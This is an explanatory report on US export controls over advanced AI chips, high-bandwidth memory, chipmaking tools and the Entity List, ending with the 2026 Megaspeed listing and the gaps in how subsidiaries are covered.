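| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Density matters because a designer could otherwise get under the threshold by splitting a powerful chip into several smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would remain in the stricter category. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are covered only if their TPP is at least 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300, so it is covered.

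Nvidia has twice designed chips to fall just under the thresholds. The 2022 thresholds also covered how quickly a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the otherwise similar H800 to China. BIS (2023) replaced the old criteria with the present categories. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. In April 2025, BIS notified Nvidia directly that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China.

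### An American design, a Taiwanese chip and a Malaysian server

Suppose TSMC makes H100 chips in Taiwan and a manufacturer in Malaysia builds eight of them into a server. Neither the chips nor the server has been in the United States, so the first test does not apply. Any American parts in the server are probably worth much less than 25% of its price. If these were the only tests, the server would probably not be subject to the EAR.

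The advanced computing rule changes the result. Nvidia's engineers designed the chip with American technology and software, and TSMC made it with American equipment, so the chip has both kinds of link to the United States. It is well above the TPP threshold, and the rule also covers servers that contain such chips. The destination test is always met because it covers the whole world. The chips were therefore subject to the EAR when they left TSMC, and the finished server is too, whoever buys it.

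In October 2022, according to Hamamoto, the rule covered only goods for China and Macau. From November 2023 it also covered goods for dozens of other countries and for companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made the scope worldwide. The Trump administration refused to enforce that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but kept the worldwide scope, Morrison Foerster notes.

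Whether the server needs a licence depends on where it goes next and who receives it:

- A Malaysian company has needed one since 19 November 2026 under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).
- A company headquartered in the United States can install the server in Malaysia without one if the seller meets certain reporting requirements.
- The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company has needed one since November 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.
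- A Malaysian reseller that sends the server to Shenzhen needs one and should expect a refusal.

A chip's route to China can also affect how BIS reviews its export. Since January 2026, BIS has considered exports of some chips to China case by case, provided that their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Pillsbury points out that this policy applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must first enter the United States to qualify. If the chip is sent directly from Taiwan or Malaysia, it still faces a presumption of denial, which means that BIS will normally refuse the export.

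### A chip designed and made in China

The Ascend 910B, a Huawei AI chip made in China by SMIC, can meet both halves of the advanced computing rule even though it has never been in the United States and has few or no American parts. SMIC's factories contain American equipment, and the chip's publicly estimated speed is at least 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of at least 5,100. Because the destination scope is worldwide, the rule applies even if the chip never leaves China.

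The rule can also make the design files from which a foundry makes a chip subject to the EAR, if a company headquartered in China used listed American software to develop them. Separately, under Huawei's footnote, SMIC needs a US licence to supply Huawei with any chip made on American equipment, regardless of the chip's speed.

On 13 May 2025 BIS applied this reasoning to Huawei's customers. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance On Advanced Computing* (2025), the guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It also covered every chip in category 3A090 designed by a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if a foundry elsewhere made the chip. BIS considered these chips likely to be subject to the EAR and said they might have been produced in violation of those regulations.

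The threat to customers came from General Prohibition 10, an older part of the EAR. It forbids anyone to buy, use, transport, finance or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it. If SMIC made an Ascend chip without a required licence, a Malaysian data centre that knew this and used the chip could itself violate the EAR, even if it had never dealt with an American company.

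BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Within days it replaced this statement with a warning to industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the guidance itself used the phrase "risks violating" and advised companies to confirm with the supplier that it had all the required authorisations.

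The first wording treated every Ascend chip as illegal, while the later one allowed that a particular chip might have been made lawfully. The difference is small for most buyers, because Huawei probably lacks the licences and a company that has read the guidance will find it hard to plead ignorance. *Throwing Away The Toaster*, a lawyer's article on Mondaq, concluded that the Ascend 910 series was "presumptively subject" to General Prohibition 10.

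The guidance probably matters most outside China, because a Chinese company that already cannot buy Nvidia's best chips has little to lose by using Huawei's Ascend chips. A Malaysian cloud provider that wants to keep buying from Nvidia may avoid Ascend chips to protect that supply, even if BIS would struggle to prove how SMIC made them.

### Whether American tools are a sufficient basis for jurisdiction

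The practical argument for the rules is that the older tests miss too many foreign-made chips. BIS argued in December 2024 that many advanced chips come from foreign manufacturers that rely on American software, technology or tools. Almost every chip factory uses some American equipment, and a control limited to American-made parts would have let TSMC keep making Huawei's chips. On this view, a government that may refuse to export a machine should also be able to control what its foreign owner makes with it.

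Critics can argue that using American tools to make a chip is too weak a connection to let the United States decide who may buy it. The connection can be even weaker when a Taiwanese company makes a chip for a Chinese customer using a Japanese machine that was built with American technology. International law usually bases jurisdiction on a state's territory or nationals, or sometimes on a serious threat to its security, and European governments argued during the 1982 pipeline dispute that goods and technology have no nationality.

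One defence of applying US law to foreign-made chips is that a foundry consents to US export rules when it buys American equipment, since it knows the rules come with the equipment and can buy elsewhere if it objects. This argument is fairly strong for the oldest rule, on goods controlled for national security, which applies only when the American technology required a written assurance from the foreign recipient. It is weaker for the rules introduced since 2020, which require no such assurance and also cover chips made on machines that TSMC had bought years earlier. A foundry also has little choice when an American machine has no good substitute.

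BIS defends the rules as targeted at particular combinations of goods, destinations, users and uses. That fairly describes the licence requirements, since most shipments of foreign-made chips still need no licence. It describes jurisdiction less convincingly, because the advanced computing rule now applies worldwide and footnotes 1 and 4 can cover almost any product of a modern chip factory.

The strength of the security argument depends on the item. An H100 can help train an AI model with military uses, so the United States has a direct interest in who receives it. An appliance controller for Huawei poses no comparable danger by itself, and the case for controlling it depends on wanting to weaken Huawei as a company.

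The United States also exempts some shipments from allies that have their own controls. Hamamoto finds that shipments from Japan are exempt from the Russia and Iran rules, and that most Japanese toolmakers shipping from Japan are exempt from the newer equipment rules. But the advanced computing rule and footnotes 1 and 4 have no exemption for Japan, so a Japanese factory can need US permission to sell to another company in Japan.

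A practical objection is that a reseller can look up a chip's speed but usually cannot inspect the machines that made it. BIS offers a model certificate that a supplier can use to state that its product would be subject to the EAR if it went to particular destinations or users. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not regard it as a complete check.

Companies that commented on the October 2022 rules warned that even large multinationals might misunderstand them, and that cautious sellers would refuse lawful business. One commenter said the rules affected tens of millions of components, software and other items. BIS rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could follow the rules, but it simplified the chip thresholds and added warning signs for sellers to look for.

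## Controlling memory makers, foundries and toolmakers

A memory maker has a lot to lose by breaking the rules, because its factories cost billions of dollars, take years to build and need a steady supply of American equipment and parts. It cannot start again under another name if BIS puts it on the Entity List, whereas the owners of a small server reseller can register a new company within days, and the reseller's customers can buy from someone else.

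These suppliers can also help BIS supervise other firms. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to report information about the firms that design AI chips. BIS chose the foundries because few of them can make such chips and each works for many designers.

A supplier at a bottleneck does not always know enough to help enforce export controls. SK Hynix can tell whether its own memory exceeds a performance limit, but TSMC may not know how fast the finished product will be or who will get it.

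### The limit on high-bandwidth memory

AI processors need fast memory, so a control on memory can limit the AI chips that Chinese factories make as well as those that China imports. On 2 December 2024 BIS announced a control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and gave companies until 31 December to comply. HBM bound for China or any other country in Country Group D:5 now needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. The control covers Korean HBM because SK Hynix and Samsung make it with American equipment, which brings it under the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

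The threshold depends on how much data a memory stack can move for its size:

**Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (gigabytes per second) ÷ area (square millimetres)**

HBM needs a licence if the result is above 2. An HBM3 stack, the type used in the H100, has 1,024 data connections that each carry up to 6.4 gigabits per second. That makes about 6,554 gigabits, or 819 gigabytes, per second. The stack measures roughly 11 by 11 millimetres, so its density is 819 ÷ 121, or about 6.8. Older types also exceed the threshold:

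| Type | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Approximate area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 |
| HBM3E | 1,180 | 121 | 9.8 |

A licence exception covers HBM with a density below 3.3, which in practice means HBM2. The exception lets a packaging plant in China receive the memory if the processor's designer bought it directly from the supplier. The plant must also account for the stacks, so that it cannot stockpile them for someone else.

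The limit does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. BIS judges the combined product by the processor's performance, so the H20 chips that Nvidia sold to China included HBM. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, alleged in 2025 that one group of suppliers had abused this exemption. By its account, a Taiwanese company had Samsung's HBM2E packaged with a cheap processor, using joints weak enough that the Chinese buyer could remove the memory and reuse it.

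Samsung had the most to lose from the control. In 2024, Reuters reported estimates that China accounted for 20% to 30% of Samsung's HBM sales, and Huawei and other Chinese companies were already stockpiling HBM. Samsung later blamed a fall in its HBM sales in early 2025 partly on US export controls. SK Hynix lost little because Nvidia was buying most of its output, and Micron sold hardly any HBM to China.

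China's stockpile softened the effect of the control. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung had supplied 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the control took effect. That would be enough for about 1.4 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

### CXMT and China's own HBM

CXMT is the Chinese company best placed to replace the Korean suppliers, but BIS left it off the Entity List in December 2024, when it added 140 other companies. Press reports attributed the omission partly to Japan, whose toolmakers sell heavily to CXMT. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that American officials had considered listing CXMT but held back to protect trade talks with China.

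BIS has restricted CXMT's factories without naming the company. Since 2022, suppliers have needed a licence to send equipment subject to the EAR to a Chinese plant that makes advanced memory, and Americans have needed one to help such a plant. Whether a plant is covered therefore depends on the definition of "advanced". BIS first used 18-nanometre half-pitch, which refers to the spacing of a chip's circuits. In December 2024 it replaced this with figures from an industry roadmap for the size of a memory cell and the amount of data stored per square millimetre.

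Six weeks later BIS concluded that the roadmap described a theoretical chip and that the chips factories actually made were slightly less dense. It raised the maximum cell area in the definition from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the minimum density from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It also added to the definition memory dies with more than 3,000 vertical connections, which HBM needs to link the layers of a stack. BIS said the change would restrict memory plants that the earlier definition had missed. CXMT's plants were very likely among them.

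CXMT can still buy tools for plants and products outside the definition, and it still uses the equipment it already owns. It was making HBM2 by 2024. The Asian press reported in late 2025 that it had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned volume production in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected it to make about 2 million stacks that year, enough for only 250,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors.

Huawei is also designing HBM. In September 2025 it announced two versions of its Ascend 950 chip that use this memory, with planned total bandwidths of 1.6 and 4 terabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, from 2024, has 4.8 terabytes per second. China can therefore design memory close to what Nvidia used two years ago, but producing it in volume seems harder, since no Chinese firm appeared in Counterpoint's HBM market shares for the second quarter of 2026.

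### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

In October 2024, the Canadian chip-analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC processor die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC informed the US government and cut off Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, because a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's product. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

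CSIS later reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. The Ascend 910C uses two of them, so the orders could have supplied up to a million chips, before any losses in packaging.

TSMC would have needed a licence for the dies both because they were for Huawei and because they were fast AI chips for a Chinese company. But it would have recognised the first reason only if it knew who the real customer was, and the second only if it knew how the chip would perform.

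In October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat more than 50 billion transistors in a product that also contains HBM as a warning sign. The threshold was easy to avoid. BIS acknowledged in 2025 that chips with fewer transistors could exceed its performance limits, and described how a customer could order a die just below the limit and have another company package it into something faster. Contracts sometimes barred foundries from examining the design file, and BIS accepted that even a foundry that could read the file might struggle to work out the chip's speed.

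In November 2024, according to Reuters, BIS ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below. In January 2025, BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List and issued its new rule for foundries at the same time. Fourteen of the companies were in China and two were in Singapore.

### The foundry due diligence rule

Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry or packager must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip in category 3A090.a, the stricter category for AI processors, unless someone BIS trusts vouches for it. "Advanced" means made with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or with transistors that are not flat. Foundries have used such processes for about ten years, so the presumption covers many phone, television and car chips.

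| Who vouches for the chip | What BIS relies on |
|---|---|
| An approved designer | The designer's own statement of the chip's performance |
| An authorized designer | The designer's statement, plus reports from the foundry |
| A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China and other D:5 countries | A count below 30 billion transistors |
| An approved packager | A count below 30 billion transistors |

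If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The H100 has 80 billion, while the main chip in a recent high-end phone has around 20 billion.

The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors that its process can fit in a square millimetre, then adding up all the dies in the package. For example, a die of 300 square millimetres on a process that fits 90 million transistors per square millimetre counts as 27 billion. That is below the limit, but two of these dies in one package count as 54 billion, so the statement has to come from whoever packages the chip.

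The other controls still apply to a chip when an approved designer vouches for it. TSMC can rely on Nvidia's figures because Nvidia is an approved designer, but those figures put the H100 in category 3A090.a, so the usual licence requirements apply.

BIS initially approved 33 designers and 24 packagers. Most of the designers are American, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, and the others include Taiwan's MediaTek and Japan's Sony. To join either list, a company applies to a committee of US agencies, which considers its compliance record, ownership and customers. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country are not eligible.

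"Authorized" status was meant for designers that BIS had not yet examined. It covers companies with headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, if they have no parent in a D:5 country and agree to share information. The foundry must fill in a questionnaire on each of these designers, with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight company and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS the answers, along with the name and quantity of each restricted or presumed-restricted chip it has sold the designer.

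If TSMC had followed this rule earlier, it could not have relied on Sophgo's word. A Chinese designer cannot be approved or authorized, so TSMC or a trusted packager would have had to confirm the transistor count. A front company in Taiwan with a concealed Chinese owner would be harder to catch, because it could qualify as an authorized designer until the questionnaire or a quarterly report revealed the owner.

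### The changes of April and November 2026

BIS had planned to end automatic authorized status for chip designers on 13 April 2026. After that date, a designer would keep the status only if it had applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications. BIS estimated that the delay would lead to about 20 more approved designers.

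The rule of 19 November 2026, best known for its controls on overseas data centres, also tightened the foundry rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS no longer accepts a transistor count from the foundry or packager if the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is located in China, another country in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. This includes a British designer with a Chinese ultimate parent. A separate provision requires a licence for all destinations for a category 3A090.a chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorized.

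Suppose a start-up in Singapore designs a car camera chip with 8 billion transistors, and TSMC makes it on a 12-nanometre process. In October 2026 TSMC could package the chip, confirm the transistor count and ship it to a German carmaker without a licence. Now TSMC has to presume that it is a data-centre chip and apply for a licence, unless BIS approves the start-up as a designer. If a Taiwanese competitor designs an identical chip, TSMC can still package it, confirm the count and ship it without a licence.

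Holland & Knight notes that Israel is outside the country groups that qualify for authorized status, so Israeli designers of chips that are actually in category 3A090.a need BIS approval or a licence for each sale.

Nikkei Asia reported in November that TSMC had paused several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked compliance. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* quotes a source who expected delays for many developers and harm to start-ups across Asia. TSMC has not confirmed the pause, and The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that nobody has said how many shipments it held or for how long. The 16/14-nanometre presumption dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware treats it as new. The change is that many small designers have lost the easiest way around it.

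South Korea's chip industry also expects to lose business. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers had used the approved-packager route to process orders from third-country designers quickly. The US closed the route to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies abroad. Whether that justifies the harm to business depends on how fast BIS approves honest designers, since a start-up that waits six months for permission to ship an ordinary chip may lose its customers.

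### Chipmaking equipment and the allies

Three of the five largest toolmakers are American: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The others are ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. When BIS restricted tools for China's advanced chip factories in October 2022, it could bind the American companies at once, but those companies risked losing sales to foreign competitors that could still supply similar machines.

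The United States therefore asked the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Dutch government had already refused to let ASML send extreme-ultraviolet scanners to China, and in September 2023 it also restricted exports of the more advanced machines from the previous generation, which use deep-ultraviolet light. A month later, BIS claimed jurisdiction over two older ASML models because they contained American parts. The Dutch government took over licensing for these models in September 2024.

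In December 2024 BIS added two foreign direct product rules, one covering selected advanced tools going anywhere in China and the other covering most other chipmaking tools when a company with footnote 5 on its Entity List entry is involved. According to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, BIS gave this footnote to 16 companies, nine of them newly listed. A single chip made with American technology can bring a foreign tool under either rule, and BIS told sellers to presume that every tool contains one. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rules therefore touch virtually every chipmaking tool in the world.

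The US rules do not bind every toolmaker, because BIS exempted exports from 33 countries that it considered to have suitable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the list. If a Korean and a Japanese company offer the same machine to a Chinese factory with a footnote 5 designation on the US Entity List, the Korean company needs a US licence to ship it from Korea, while the Japanese company needs only any permission Japan requires. The exemption rewards governments for adopting controls and lets BIS put pressure on those that haven't.

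The allied controls are still narrower than the American ones. They mostly restrict types of machine, while the United States also restricts sales to named companies and to any factory that makes advanced chips. A Chinese chipmaker can therefore lawfully buy some Japanese or Dutch tools for a plant that no American company may supply. A House of Representatives committee reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had spent $38 billion on tools from the five largest makers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Many of these tools went to factories that make older chips, which governments have deliberately left outside the controls.

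Servicing is another gap in the controls. A scanner needs spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment, and its output falls without them. American toolmakers withdrew staff from advanced Chinese factories in October 2022, when BIS began requiring licences for Americans who support such plants. ASML has continued to service many machines in China, and American officials have pressed the Dutch government to restrict this work. Unlike an export ban, a servicing ban would affect machines that China already has.

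In 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in both chambers. The bill would give allied governments a few months to match American controls on equipment and servicing. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. The threat is credible against ASML because its scanners use light sources made in San Diego.

Supporters of the bill argue that under the present arrangement American companies lose sales while China still gets the tools. That is a good argument wherever a foreign machine can do the same job. However, the bill would put pressure on the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose cooperation matters most. Their officials know their companies' customers and can inspect company records, and they might do less of this work if Washington overruled them.

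### Foreign-owned factories in China

The equipment controls also affected chip factories in China owned by companies from allied countries. Samsung makes flash memory, used for storage, in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. These plants need American tools and parts, but the October 2022 controls covered advanced factories in China regardless of who owned them.

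BIS first gave the companies temporary permission, then made them "validated end users", which allowed suppliers to send approved items to a named factory without a licence for each shipment. Samsung and SK Hynix received this status for their equipment in October 2023, with no end date, and TSMC followed in 2024. In return, the companies had to accept conditions on how they used the items and keep records that BIS could check.

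The Trump administration announced in August 2025 that the arrangement would end on 31 December. BIS called the status a loophole that favoured a few foreign companies over American ones. It said it would license what the factories needed to keep operating, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. It expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year.

That would have been a heavy burden for an agency with few staff. A late licence for a spare part can also stop a production line. Just before the deadline, BIS approved annual licences that let Samsung and SK Hynix import tools during 2026. TSMC also received one for its Nanjing plant.

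An annual licence avoids most of the paperwork but leaves the companies much less secure than before. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of their memory in these plants and cannot move production quickly, so BIS can use each renewal to demand tighter limits or more information. The companies must also decide whether to invest in factories they may not be allowed to modernise.

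## Naming companies: the Entity List and ownership rules

The Entity List restricts exports according to who will receive them, whereas the limits on processors and memory depend on what an item can do and where it is going. BIS can use the list to stop a company from buying even an American cooling fan that an unlisted company next door could buy without a licence.

BIS started the list in 1997 because of concerns about the spread of nuclear weapons. It later widened the grounds for listing to cover any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, and it now usually uses this broader ground when it adds technology companies.

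### How a company gets on the list and off it

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body, decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the State, Defense and Energy Departments are members. The Treasury takes part "where appropriate". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lets any member agency propose a company to the chair. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all the members agree to wait, and it can add a company by majority vote. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two higher committees and then to the President.

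The standard of proof is much lower than in a criminal case. According to the Federal Register (2025), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to show that the company broke any law.

This low standard makes sense for a preventive measure, since a server can reach China long before a prosecutor can prove who sent it. But BIS usually publishes only a sentence or two of reasons, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence. In March 2025, BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence for developing AI models and chips for military purposes. The academy said the decision had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*.

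For each company, the committee specifies which items need a licence, how BIS will review applications and whether suppliers can use any licence exceptions. The strictest entries cover everything subject to the EAR and carry a presumption of denial. Others cover only goods on the US control list, or provide for case-by-case review.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also penalises foreign suppliers. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to a $36 million penalty for supplying foreign-made sensors and car software to Huawei companies on the Entity List, according to the bureau's *News and Updates*.

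Removing a company from the list is harder than adding one. A company can send the committee a written request, but removal needs a unanimous vote, so one agency can block it unless the others escalate the decision and win. The company cannot appeal a refusal within BIS. Some requests succeed. In November 2025, BIS removed one Chinese company from the list and six aliases from another company's entry. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* attributes the decision partly to promises of better export compliance.

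### Telling one supplier by letter

The committee can also decide to inform a supplier privately instead of changing the public list. BIS then notifies the supplier in an "is informed" letter that it needs a licence for a particular customer.

BIS also uses such letters for products. The April 2025 licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip and a similar one for AMD's MI308 became public through company filings. A Commerce spokesperson then confirmed both, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

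A letter is quick and avoids a public warning that would give the customer time to stockpile. It works well when one company makes the product, as with the H20, but it binds only the company that receives it. It therefore works badly for servers, which a buyer can get from dozens of builders and resellers. A reseller in Dubai that has never heard of the letter can go on selling to the same customer.

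### Megaspeed: from investigation to listing

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is the most prominent recent example of a listing. It was called 7Road International and was an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company until March 2023, when it changed its name and owner. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

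Those purchases may have been lawful. Before November 2026, a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia generally needed no US licence for advanced chips unless its parent company was in a country such as China. Megaspeed was suspected of passing some of the chips on to China. It denies any wrongdoing.

The Commerce and Justice Departments described their investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the sequence. Commerce opened the case in 2024, after its own monitoring of chip sales found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department then took the lead in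 a criminal investigation, but the joint statement announced no charges.

Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. It found too little evidence to show that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence over the declarations, and said it had received limited information from the United States and other countries. The police gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, and are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

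For more than a year after the inspection, BIS did not list the company. Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce about it in an October 2025 letter, which described a "network of shell companies and subsidiaries" (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). Nvidia said at various times that it had found no evidence of diversion. But it sells most of its data-centre chips through intermediaries (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*), so it may not know where they end up.

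On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. BIS listed it ten days later.

According to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026), Bessent said the Treasury, State and War Departments and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the list, "but Commerce has the pen". The Trade Representative has no seat on the committee, but the three departments would have been a majority of its five members.

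The procedure helps explain how Commerce could delay a listing that most of the committee wanted. Commerce chairs the committee, and the 30-day deadline for a vote starts only when the chair circulates a proposal. An agency can go to a higher committee only after a vote or a missed deadline, so this option is of little use if Commerce has not circulated the agency's proposal. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days, according to Gulf News' *Commerce Department adds Singapore firm and six others to entity list*.

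The risk of alerting a suspect can be a good reason to delay a listing, but it was a weak one here because BIS agents had already visited the company and questioned its chief executive. Diplomacy may partly explain the delay. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

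### The seven companies and their objections

BIS said it listed all seven companies because of a significant risk that they would take part in diverting advanced computing products. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* notes that BIS did not name the products or the recipients. Suppliers now need a licence to send the companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse to grant one. Shipments already on their way could continue if they arrived within 30 days.

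| Company | Where BIS lists it | Connection to the case |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The company under investigation |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | A Megaspeed subsidiary that borrowed from Apex |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | A Megaspeed subsidiary, according to The Straits Times; MSFusion denies any shareholding link |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Shares Megaspeed's name; Malaysia's trade ministry says it is not a Malaysian company |
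| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | A Megaspeed subsidiary |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | An Alibaba subsidiary that lent money to Speedmatrix |

Lowyat.NET's *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* reports MSFusion's denial, and IBTimes UK's *Alibaba's AI Boom Meets NVIDIA Scandal* reports the ministry's statement. "PT" is the usual prefix of an Indonesian company, so BIS may have listed the firm with that prefix under the wrong country.

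The inclusion of Apex drew the strongest objection. Alibaba called it "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to use all legal avenues to challenge the decision. BIS has not publicly accused Apex over any particular shipment, but Apex has large financial ties to the case. It lent money to Speedmatrix in 2024, and Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral. If Speedmatrix had defaulted, Apex might have been able to claim its servers. Any such transfer within Malaysia now needs a US licence if the servers are subject to the EAR.

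Fakti.bg's *Reuters: $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals* reports, citing internal documents that Reuters reviewed, that Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in deals in 2024 and 2025, and that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity. The documents do not prove that any chips went to China. Renting capacity in Malaysia to a Chinese customer was different from shipping chips to China, and the United States did not directly restrict such rentals until the data-centre rule of 19 November 2026.

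Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, and it has hired an American law firm to count its processors and review its compliance.

### The missing footnote

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, noticed that none of the seven entries had footnote 4, which brings many more foreign-made goods under the EAR. BIS had applied the footnote to Chinese companies it listed over access to AI chips. McGuire argued that because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, a listing without the footnote would do essentially nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying them.

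BIS rejected this reading. Its spokesperson, Thomas Wackman, said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip came from. An exporter could still apply for a licence. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains why BIS is probably right about the fastest chips. An H100 from Taiwan is already subject to the EAR under the advanced computing rule, so an ordinary Entity List entry is enough to restrict it.

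McGuire's point is stronger for slower chips and other equipment. Suppose a Taiwanese company sells Speedmatrix two products, neither of which contains American parts apart from the Nvidia chips in the first:

- A server with eight H100s has needed a licence for Malaysia since 19 November 2026 under the data-centre rule. Since 23 November BIS has also been expected to refuse the application, because Speedmatrix is on the list.
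- A network switch built around a Taiwanese chip needs no licence, even if the chip's maker used American machines. With footnote 4 on Speedmatrix's entry, the switch would probably need one.

A data centre needs switches as well as servers, so the footnote would have made Megaspeed's business harder to run. McGuire suggested that BIS had either overlooked the footnote or deliberately limited the restrictions. BIS has not publicly explained the omission.

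Neither version of the listing takes away the chips Megaspeed already has. Its most immediate problem may be in Malaysia, where the trade ministry said it would advise data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The listing will also make American spare parts hard to get.

### Why subsidiaries escape

Until September 2025, BIS applied the "legally distinct" standard. Restrictions on a listed company also covered a branch it opened in the same country under another name, because the branch was legally the same company. They did not cover a subsidiary until BIS listed it separately. BIS has suspended the rule that replaced this standard, so the standard applies again during the suspension.

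For Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, the gap lasted two years. BIS listed Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan, until March 2025. Until then, a seller that checked one of the subsidiaries against the list would have found no match. The list itself did not stop the subsidiaries from buying ordinary American components, though a sale could still have needed a licence for another reason, such as the speed of the chip or the seller's knowledge that the goods were for the parent.

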